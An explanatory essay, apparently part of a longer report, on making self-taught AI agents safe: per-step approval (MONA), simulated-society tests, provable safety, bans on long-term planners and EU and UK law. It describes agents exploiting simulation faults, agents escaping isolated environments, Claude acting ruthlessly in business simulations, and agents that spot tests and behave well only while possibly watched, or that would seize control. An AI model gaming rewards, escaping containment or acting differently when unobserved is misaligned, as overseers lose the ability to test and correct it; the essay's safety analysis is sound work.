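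A language model could draw on human text for a list of likely goals and common mistakes, but a self-taught system would need another source. It would also have to model people in detail, which would give up the advantage that Kumar and Garrabrant saw in systems that know little about people.

An assistance game can give a system less reason to manipulate feedback than Silver and Sutton's plan does, because the system treats a user's report only as evidence of what she wants. If it pressured her into giving a good report, it should give that report less weight, but it will do so only if its model of human behaviour includes the effects of pressure.

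### Approval of each step

Judging one proposed action may be easier than working out everything a person wants. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a training method based on such judgements. For each step, the agent receives the immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Training reinforces the step based on these two numbers and ignores later rewards.

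Suppose an agent can make a company's complaint form harder to find. The work gives a reward of −1 now, and the drop in complaints gives a reward of 10 later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds these to get 9, which makes the agent more likely to take this step. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no good reason for the change gives it an approval of 0, so the step scores −1. If the agent instead repairs the fault that customers complain about, also with a reward of −1 now, the overseer might expect a later benefit of 6, which gives the repair a score of 5.

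The overseer doesn't approve steps whose purpose she can't understand, so the agent has no reason to learn them as part of a secret plan, even if she doesn't recognise that it is cheating. *MONA* presents this as a way to reduce multi-step reward hacking. Single-step hacks remain possible, since an agent can learn to make one action look better than it is, but the researchers consider these easier to deal with.

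MONA also improves on rewarding only short-term results, because the agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later. But it can plan ahead only as well as the overseer can judge, a limit that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. The method needs no recorded human examples, though someone has to provide approval throughout training. Developers could train a model to imitate the overseer's scores, but the agent might then learn to exploit that model's errors.

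### Social motives in the reward function

Byrnes wants to give an AI social motives of its own, like the innate drives he thinks make people kind, so that it would not depend on someone's approval. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that writing a reward function that would produce such motives is an unsolved problem and one of his main research interests.

In his account, people's social drives compete with other drives, such as the desire to avoid pain. A captured revolutionary may endure torture rather than betray his friends if the reward of being admired outweighs the pain. An AI's designers could set the strength of each drive, and might give it more compassion and less desire for status than most people have.

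Byrnes argues that understanding human social instincts would probably help people build safe AI, but he does not claim to have a working plan. Designers would have to reproduce those instincts in software and also make sure that the AI's compassion was directed at people, since humans can feel compassion for animals and even teddy bears.

Even a faithful copy might develop in unexpected ways as the AI learned and invented things. Byrnes suggests that people might accept this, as they accept that the next generation will make its own choices. A critic replies that earlier generations could usually repair their predecessors' mistakes, whereas a powerful AI might make permanent ones. Byrnes agrees that relying on one such system would create a single point of failure for the whole future, but defends the approach as possibly the least bad option.

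### What the methods cost

AlphaGo's move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The table compares how much these methods would limit discovery of a valuable action that people would take equally rarely.

| Method | What people supply | Whether the system could take the action |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | A good model of human behaviour and its rate of harm | At most 1% of the time |
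| Pessimistic imitator | Human examples, then help when the models disagree | Only if every plausible model allows it and the KL limit is loose enough |
| Kosoy's method | A finite list of hypotheses and an advisor who avoids traps | Yes, after enough delegation |
| Plaut and colleagues' methods | Answers on request | Possibly, but the guarantee only promises to match the mentor |
| Assistance game | Behaviour to learn from and a theory of how it reflects goals | Yes, if it serves the inferred goal |
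| MONA | An approval score for each step | Only if its immediate reward or approval is high enough |
| Social reward function | An understanding of human social drives | Yes |

Kosoy's agent could make routine use of an action its advisor rarely takes, but finding that action would require delegating to the advisor many times. If the advisor's chance of taking the best action falls from one in ten to one in 10,000, the bound on delegations rises by a factor of up to about 180. Where human skill is already high, an AI system can stay close to human behavior while sacrificing little performance, as Diplodocus showed by beating most of its human opponents.

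The methods also differ in when they need people. Quantilizers and imitators normally learn from human examples before they act, so a system that relied on them would no longer be fully self-taught. MONA and the mentor methods could guide a system that had learned its skills alone, but they would need people's time for as long as it met new situations. Most of the human work on a social reward function would come before training, in understanding the drives well enough to program them.

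More human effort will not help if people cannot judge the proposed action. Suppose a mentor has to decide on a chip layout that works for reasons no engineer understands. The mentor could approve it on trust, reject it, or build the chip and test it where a failure would do no harm.

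## Testing self-taught systems in simulation

David Silver hopes to test AI agents by first raising them in simulated worlds and watching how they act there, where failures would hurt nobody. In April 2026, WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* reported his argument that developers will be able to see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent agents. People will be among the less intelligent agents if Silver's company, Ineffable, succeeds.

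Simulation lets developers restart a simulated world after a disaster, repeat one situation thousands of times with small changes, and give an agent powers that nobody would give it in reality.

Silver told WIRED that agents in his simulations would learn to achieve goals and work together, but would say little about what the simulations might look like. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia's announcement of its investment, that the system will learn "in a world built to teach it", but they do not discuss safety. According to Kahn, Wojciech Czarnecki, one of the new cofounders, who will oversee the science team, worked at DeepMind on teams of agents that learned to play capture the flag in simulated three-dimensional worlds.

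### Cannell's simulated societies

Jake Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) develops the idea much further. Cannell wants to raise agents in simulated societies, score them on how much they help others, and release only designs that do well. *Blog post review* (2022), a reader's summary, calls the proposal's implications for alignment potentially important.

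*Empowerment* is a measure of how much an agent's choice of action affects what it will observe later. If an agent can reliably reach any of eight distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In a locked cell where every action leads to the same view, it is 0. Cannell expects any highly intelligent agent to seek empowerment at first, because having more options helps with almost any goal. His agents would then change as they developed:

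1. The agent begins by seeking empowerment for itself, which drives it to explore and learn.
2. It learns to predict the other agents around it, including what they want.
3. Its designers connect that learned model of others' wants to the agent's own goals.
4. The agent gradually stops seeking power for itself and starts helping others get what they want, or at least giving them more options.

The third step is difficult because nobody knows in advance where in the network the model of other agents will form. Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem with simple inborn circuits that help the brain find the learned ones by responding at the same moments. He suggests using inspection tools to find the model in an early agent, then using it as a guide for later agents. Finding it may be harder than finding a plan inside a self-taught game network, where researchers knew what a plan would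 look like.

Giving people more options is also different from giving them what they want. A woman who gives her savings to her children has fewer options afterwards, so an agent that protects her options might try to stop her.

Cannell calls his test worlds *simboxes*, short for simulation sandboxes. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might look like the building game Minecraft or a complete fantasy world. An agent would grow up, gain great power, and then either save or destroy the world. Magic would replace technology, so designers could see what an agent did with the equivalent of a nuclear weapon without teaching it any real physics.

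The agents would live and die without learning that their worlds were simulated. Those worlds would have little technology and no words for computation or simulation. Cannell argues that a genius like Einstein, raised in a village around 400 BCE, would probably have become a farmer, or at best a philosopher like Plato. He concludes that without modern knowledge, even a design capable of superhuman intelligence would pose almost no risk of escape.

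Cannell worries more about religion. An agent that expects a reward in an afterlife for good behaviour has a selfish reason to be kind, so its kindness is little evidence that it cares about others. He therefore wants worlds whose belief systems lack divine judgement, or whose gods judge something unrelated to helping others. He admits that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in divine judgement. They did so without knowing about computers, so agents in a low-technology world might also come to suspect that someone was judging them.

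### Whether a lack of human data keeps agents ignorant

A language model is trained on text about computers, simulations and tests of AI systems. Cannell advises against even trying to contain a superhuman system with that knowledge in a simbox, a simulated test environment. A self-taught system starts without that knowledge because it isn't trained on human data, so it should be easier to keep ignorant of these subjects.

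However, the simulated world can reintroduce human data. Cannell expects human writers and language models to create his worlds, and suggests that people might enter them to guide the first agents. The agents would learn from whatever these creators put in, including hints the creators had not noticed.

The companies' ambitions are a greater problem. Huang and Lin hope that Ineffable's system will rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then go beyond them. An agent that invented computers for itself could easily come up with the idea of simulation. Cannell's low-technology worlds prevent this by holding back the abilities that Ineffable wants to develop.

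Cannell can reply that a simbox tests a design, so the tested agent never has to leave the simulation. Developers would train a new agent of the same design in the real world, which would take one extra training run. But the new agent would have different experiences, and a design does not fully determine what a network learns. For example, separate training runs of AlphaZero preferred different replies to the same chess opening.

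Silver's own criticism of language models also suggests that an agent's ignorance of the real world cannot last. He said in WIRED that a language model released among people who believed the Earth was flat would go on believing this too, unless it could interact with the world. An agent confined to a simulation has a similar problem, because it can discover only the physics its designers programmed. To make discoveries about the real world, it will eventually need data from that world.

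### Good behaviour that pays

Suppose an agent in a simulated village gains 1 unit a day by trading with a weaker neighbour. It could instead rob the neighbour today and lose all trade from tomorrow onward. If it values each day's gain at 0.9 times the previous day's, the future trade is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 units. The table compares an agent that is indifferent to its neighbour with one that cares enough never to rob it.

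| Neighbour | Gain from robbery | Value of future trade | Indifferent agent | Caring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 9 | Trades | Trades |
| Rich | 20 | 9 | Robs | Trades |
| Has nothing to trade | 5 | 0 | Robs | Leaves it alone |

Developers who watched only the ordinary neighbour could not tell the agents apart, however long they watched. Agents in a peaceful simulated society may cooperate only because it benefits them, and that incentive would no longer protect people if a system became so capable that it had nothing to gain from them.

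This mistake matters more when developers use the test to select designs. Suppose they test 1,000 designs, of which 10 produce caring agents, 100 produce agents that cooperate only while it benefits them, and the rest produce openly selfish agents. If cooperation always benefits the agents in the simulation, even the openly selfish ones might behave well. If the test still removes all the openly selfish designs but no others, 110 designs pass, and only 9% of those are caring. Adding situations where agents gain by causing harm might catch 90 of the 100 designs that cooperate only for gain. The 20 remaining designs would be the 10 caring ones and the 10 self-interested ones that are best at passing the test.

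### Agents that exploit the simulation

In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed how thoroughly self-taught agents can search a simulated world for ways to earn reward. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, they trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek through self-play. The hiders earned reward when all of them were out of sight and lost reward when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. All the agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no reward for doing so.

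After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and within 10 million more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The researchers thought this would be the last new strategy, but after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so a seeker holding the box beneath it could move the box too. The hiders responded by locking up every box before they built a shelter.

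In other versions of the game, hiders used faults in the physics engine to force ramps out of the play area, and seekers used such faults to launch themselves into the air.

For safety tests, when agents discover a fault matters as much as what the fault is. Strategies had seemed settled for about 270 million games before the seekers started riding boxes, so a team that stopped watching after 300 million would have missed it. The agents rode boxes because it earned reward, not to break the simulation, and nothing in their training marked it as a fault rather than a feature of the world. Likewise, an agent could exploit a fault that gave it access to the computer running the simulation, without first working out that it was in one. Good behaviour can also depend on a fault, for example if stealing rarely works because simulated objects slip out of an agent's hands.

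In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached real systems from environments that should have isolated them. All of these agents were built on language models first trained on human text. In *AI #178*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the cases involving OpenAI's agents happened mainly because the models were misaligned, rather than because the barriers were weak.

### From the simulation to the real world

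Robotics experiments can show how much behaviour can change outside a simulation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz et al., 2018) describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested positions, entirely in simulation and without human demonstrations. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, got stuck or reached 50 positions in a row. The average was 43 in simulation and 19 on the real hand, where individual trials ranged from 1 to 50.

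The real hand did that well only because the team had varied properties of the simulation, such as friction and the block's weight, throughout training. Without these variations, the real hand averaged about 1. Training in many versions of a world can therefore prepare a system for one it has never seen. But the engineers had a good idea of which physical properties might differ, and nobody has a similar list of how real people differ from simulated ones.

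The robot hand became clumsier when it moved to the real world, and developers would soon notice that. They might not notice a change in how an agent treats people, because this could happen without any loss of skill. The agent might have learned a goal that matched good behaviour only in the simulation (goal misgeneralisation). It might also find opportunities that were missing from the simulation. A simulated world has to run on a small part of the world's computing power, so developers cannot use it to test what an agent would do with access to much more. An agent whose plans required that access might look cautious throughout the test because it had no way to begin.

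Making a simulation more realistic can make the agent harder to contain. Adding realistic banks, computer networks and people reveals more about how the agent would treat a bank's customers, for example, but makes the simulation less safe to run because it also teaches the agent more about the outside world.

### When a system can recognise a test

Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models, all first trained on human text, could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people.

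A model may behave worse when it recognises that it is being tested. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes business simulations by the company Andon Labs in which Anthropic's model Claude behaved ruthlessly. The AI safety researcher known as Davidad thinks this happened because Anthropic's training had taught Claude to treat tests as games in which breaking the rules is fine. This is his explanation, not an experimental result, but if he is right, a test could make a system look worse than it would be in use.

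A self-taught agent might learn to recognise tests without having read about them. If simulated customers always answer within two seconds and real ones take hours, the agent can tell the two settings apart by the delay alone. It can learn that different behaviour is rewarded in each setting without understanding why the settings differ.

An agent that understood it might be in a simulation could behave well because it was unsure whether its world was real. Suppose it would gain 10 from a harmful act in the real world but lose 90 if the act took place in a test and its developers shut it down. It would expect to gain from the act only if it were more than 90% sure that the world was real. Developers could try to keep its confidence below that level, but the agent would have a reason to look for evidence of whether it was in a test. Cannell also wants to rule out this kind of good behaviour,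 because it lasts only as long as the agent believes that someone may be judging it.

### What an informative test would include

A useful test would give the agent chances to gain by harming others, including some large gains. It would include weaker agents that could never repay a kindness or take revenge, and moments when nobody in the simulated world seemed to be watching. It would also let the agent defeat every rival, because a selfish agent may need allies before it has power, which makes its behaviour afterwards more informative.

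Developers could check the test by running it on an agent they had trained to be selfish. If that agent passed, the test could not detect selfishness, and a pass by any other agent would be little evidence that it was unselfish.

Developers would also need *held-out worlds*, which they never use for training or for choosing between designs. Otherwise, an agent could learn what earns a good score in the test worlds, and developers who kept adjusting a design until it passed would be training it on the test. These worlds should differ in their rules, rewards and inhabitants as well as their scenery. Suppose an agent behaves well in 20 worlds drawn at random from a large collection. The developers can be 95% confident only that it would behave badly in less than about 14% of that collection. Running each world a million times would not improve this figure much, because it depends on the number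 of different worlds. The figure also does not apply to the real world, which is not part of the collection.

The weaker agents must also be convincing. People who shoot video game characters are not usually cruel, since they know the characters feel nothing. An agent that could tell the weaker agents were simple scripts might treat them just as carelessly, and this would be poor evidence of how it would treat people. But if developers make the weaker agents more like real minds, those agents may be able to suffer. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible, and storing any agents that matter morally so that someone could revive them later.

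## Limiting scope, proving safety and regulating by law

AlphaZero pursues winning without restraint. It will sacrifice any piece to improve its chances, and nothing in its training would make it go easy on an opponent. It is harmless because it can only make moves on a board, which cannot steal money or injure anyone. Its designers knew this limit, so they did not have to test its behavior in a simulated society.

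Developers could protect people from more capable self-taught systems by limiting them to tasks where ruthlessness does no damage. For systems with wider powers, some researchers want a mathematical proof of safety, and others want a legal ban until someone can show that the systems are safe.

### Keeping systems to narrow domains

A narrow task doesn't make a system safe if it can act on the wider world. The agent in the complaints example had only one task, but it did harm by sending messages to customers. AlphaZero's actions were as narrow as its task, and nothing outside the game affected its reward. A chip-design system would be similar if it could only produce layouts and a simulator scored them. Engineers would still have to check the layouts for faults, but they could finish before a factory built anything, whereas a message to a customer takes effect as soon as she reads it.

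Narrow systems can also be very useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that they already outperform people at predicting protein structures, playing chess and detecting cancer in medical images, and can outperform powerful general systems in their own fields. It also warns that narrow agents trying to preserve themselves might collude if they had complementary skills, or that one might build a more capable version of itself. AlphaZero could do neither, since it had no way to contact another system or run new code. A collection of narrow systems would therefore be safer if developers also restricted the connections between them.

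In 2024, Michael Cohen described his proposal for limiting a more general agent on the Center for AI Policy podcast. The agent works with a person in a sealed room, and its training is divided into episodes. To leave, the person must press a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice could change the outside world, but those changes come too late to affect its reward for that episode. This removes the incentive to influence the outside world, although an agent could still learn a longer-term goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

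Cohen acknowledges that the sealed room would be inconvenient for some uses, because the agent could not interact quickly with the economy. Commercial pressure favours agents with fewer limits. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can invent new sciences and industries as people have done. Scientific pressure also favours fewer limits, because a system that learns only from a simulator cannot discover where the simulator is wrong.

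Ineffable may still begin with narrow domains. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives a 33% chance that the company's first headline result will be in games or simulated environments, 18% for mathematics and 5% for robotics. These are forecasts about a company that has published no results. If it starts that way, giving the system laboratory equipment, money or contact with customers would make it more useful, but would also remove some of the protection AlphaZero had because it could act only on a game board.

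### Guaranteed safe AI

People trust bridges and aircraft that could kill them because engineers can estimate how often they will fail. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for similar assurance from developers of powerful AI. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Their approach has three parts:

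- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

For a warehouse robot, the world model might give the chance that each movement leads to a collision. The specification might allow at most one injury per ten million hours, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot stays within that limit. The shields described earlier are a simple version of this idea because they use a model to block actions that are too risky.

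The guarantee does not depend on how the system gained its abilities or on whether anyone can interpret its network. It could therefore work for a system that learned without human examples, but people would still have to supply or check a great deal.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. MuZero's learned model is a black box, and an auditor of a more advanced version might find concepts that no person has. People would probably need a separate model, perhaps one that an AI system wrote in a form they could read.

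Human behaviour is especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a range of actions a person might take and proving safety for all of them. For example, the verifier might show that a robot is safe whether a worker stops, turns or runs towards it. A wider range gives more protection but allows the robot fewer actions.

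Engineers already write specifications for limited dangers such as collisions. "Never harm anyone" is much harder to specify, because people disagree about what counts as harm and an action's effects can depend on almost anything. One advantage of a specification over many reward functions is that a system can satisfy it completely. The delivery robot rewarded for speed always gained by going faster, but a robot that has met its safety limit gains nothing by being even safer. However, a system seeking reward may still cause harms that the specification omits, or find plans that look safe only because the world model is wrong.

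**The verifier.** Formal proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, and harder for neural networks. An agent that keeps learning is harder still to verify, because a proof about its current policy doesn't cover later ones. Developers could instead have the verifier check each plan before the agent carries it out. This would work however the network changed, but only if the verifier could check plans as fast as the agent made them.

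The main objection is that the real world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that the verifier proves safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes one decision a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over that period is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100 million.

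They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for a safety proof. But the system could do harm with a model that was accurate only for its own plan, while the proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. Their final and stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that other people can challenge them.

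Since 2024, the clearest progress relevant to this approach has been in finding proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that machine learning would make this easier, and AI systems have since produced many Lean proofs of new mathematical results. Those proofs are about precisely defined objects, so they do not help show whether a model of a hospital or a market is accurate. Shielding methods from 2025 and 2026 still either need people to supply a model of the dangers or give weaker guarantees when the system learns that model itself. The working examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* come mainly from settings such as aircraft and robot control, where engineers know or can control much of the environment.

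### The proposal to ban capable long-term planners

Without a proof, developers would have to rely on tests. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the most dangerous tendencies of a capable *long-term planning agent*. Such an agent is designed to make plans and to prefer the ones it expects to serve a goal best over a long period. Reinforcement learning agents with distant goals are the main example.

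If people can withhold reward from such an agent, it has an incentive to remove their control when it can. Developers could test whether it would do so by giving it a real opportunity, but this is dangerous because the agent might succeed. They could instead give it a fake opportunity, but the test is informative only if the agent believes the opportunity is real. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well, since it must pass to be released.

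Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that an agent would seize control if it could. They test it with a fake opportunity that 95% of such agents would take if they didn't recognise the test, and the agent passes. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1% if it couldn't recognise the test but stays at 20% if it could, and the developers see the same result either way. Cohen expects such tests to work for years on agents that cannot recognise them, and he thinks developers could learn nothing from this record about agents that can.

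Bengio and colleagues would therefore ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the podcast, Cohen suggested that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce them. He did not settle on a threshold. Governments could sign treaties to extend the ban abroad, or restrict exports of the necessary hardware. They could relax the rules once researchers could reliably show that an agent was safe.

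Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he does not expect them to act in radically superhuman ways, however capable they become. A system's legal status would then depend partly on how it gained its abilities. The ban would clearly cover a powerful self-taught agent that planned years ahead. Cohen called current language models an "unholy hybrid" because they get most of their strength from imitation but also learn from reward.

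The ban would restrict long-term planning, which Silver and Sutton see as one of the main benefits of learning from experience. Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems, but he thinks governments can't wait until researchers know exactly which ones are dangerous.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, agrees that developers should not build highly capable long-term planners. He objects to judging danger by the computing power used in training, because agents can also become more capable by computing for longer during use. For example, search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 Elo points without any change to its network. He adds that an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

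He proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row on its own. The simplest version of his rule lets regulators treat sequences of T − 1 actions as the test for sequences of T actions: if every shorter sequence has a very low risk, they can treat the longer ones as low-risk. Counting actions is easier than measuring an agent's effects on the world. But if the shortest harmful plan has 1,000 steps, every sequence of 999 is safe, and regulators get no warning before the last step. A single action can also start a program that runs for months.

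By Cohen's own account, most academics who disagree with him either decline to speculate or say that other risks concern them more. One substantial objection is that if inspectors could read an agent's plans as well as watch its behaviour, the agent could not hide a bad intention just by behaving well during a test. The proposal allows for such advances, but the plans that researchers have read in game-playing networks are far simpler than a plan to escape human control.

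### What current law covers

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*. Under the Act's definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces in *General-purpose AI models*, a model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of different tasks competently, and be capable of being built into many other systems. The definition mentions models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts), but only as an example. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, lists reinforcement learning as another training method. A model can therefore fall under the definition without learning from human data.

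The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are less clear about such systems. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A self-taught system that controlled machines might not be able to do any of this. But the test is only indicative. A model that fails it can still count if it is general enough, and Freshfields notes that a model that meets it does not count if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

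The table applies the definition and the guidelines to four possible self-taught systems that used more than 10²³ operations.

| System offered in the EU | Meets the indicative test? | Likely to count as general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program | No | No, because its task is narrow |
| A chip designer | No | Probably not |
| An agent that does many kinds of engineering but produces no language | No | Possibly, if it shows significant generality |
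| The same agent after learning to write | Yes | Very probably |

The third case is the most uncertain, because the definition does not specify how many tasks a model must be able to perform to count as general. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. A model outside this category could still fall under other parts of the Act, which regulate AI systems according to their use.

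The definition also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A self-taught agent might do its most dangerous exploration during this period. The Act requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks once they know that a general-purpose model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes a *systemic risk*. But this requirement doesn't apply to models that are not general-purpose. A British company such as Ineffable would have these duties only if it placed its model on the EU market.

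Some of the duties would reveal little about a self-taught system. Companies must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and a company that used no human data could easily do both. Regulators would learn more from a description of the reward function and the training environment. The extra duties for models with systemic risk are more relevant because they include adversarial testing, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

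California's SB 53 raises a different problem because its definition of a foundation model refers to training on a broad data set. AlphaGo Zero trained on stored games, which could count as a data set, but a narrow one. An agent that stored its experience from thousands of different environments would fit the definition better. Oak Lab wants its algorithms to learn without storing data, so it could argue that they have no data set. The phrase "broad data set" does not require people to have produced the data, so the law could cover a general self-taught system, but this remains uncertain.

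### The British state's investment in Ineffable

The British state is helping to fund the development of a self-taught system. The British Business Bank, a government-owned development bank, invested $20 million in Ineffable's $1.1 billion funding round. The government's Sovereign AI Fund, which Computer Weekly puts at £500 million, also invested an undisclosed amount. The fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million, according to the UK government's April 2026 press release, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*.

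Sovereign AI (2026) says that, besides funding, it is helping start-ups, including Ineffable, with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Bengio and colleagues want governments to control computing power and other resources that developers could use to build a sufficiently capable long-term planner.

The announcements from the bank, the government and the fund mention no safety conditions. The investment agreements might contain some that the parties have not published. The bank says its investment does not imply that it or the government endorses Ineffable or its products.
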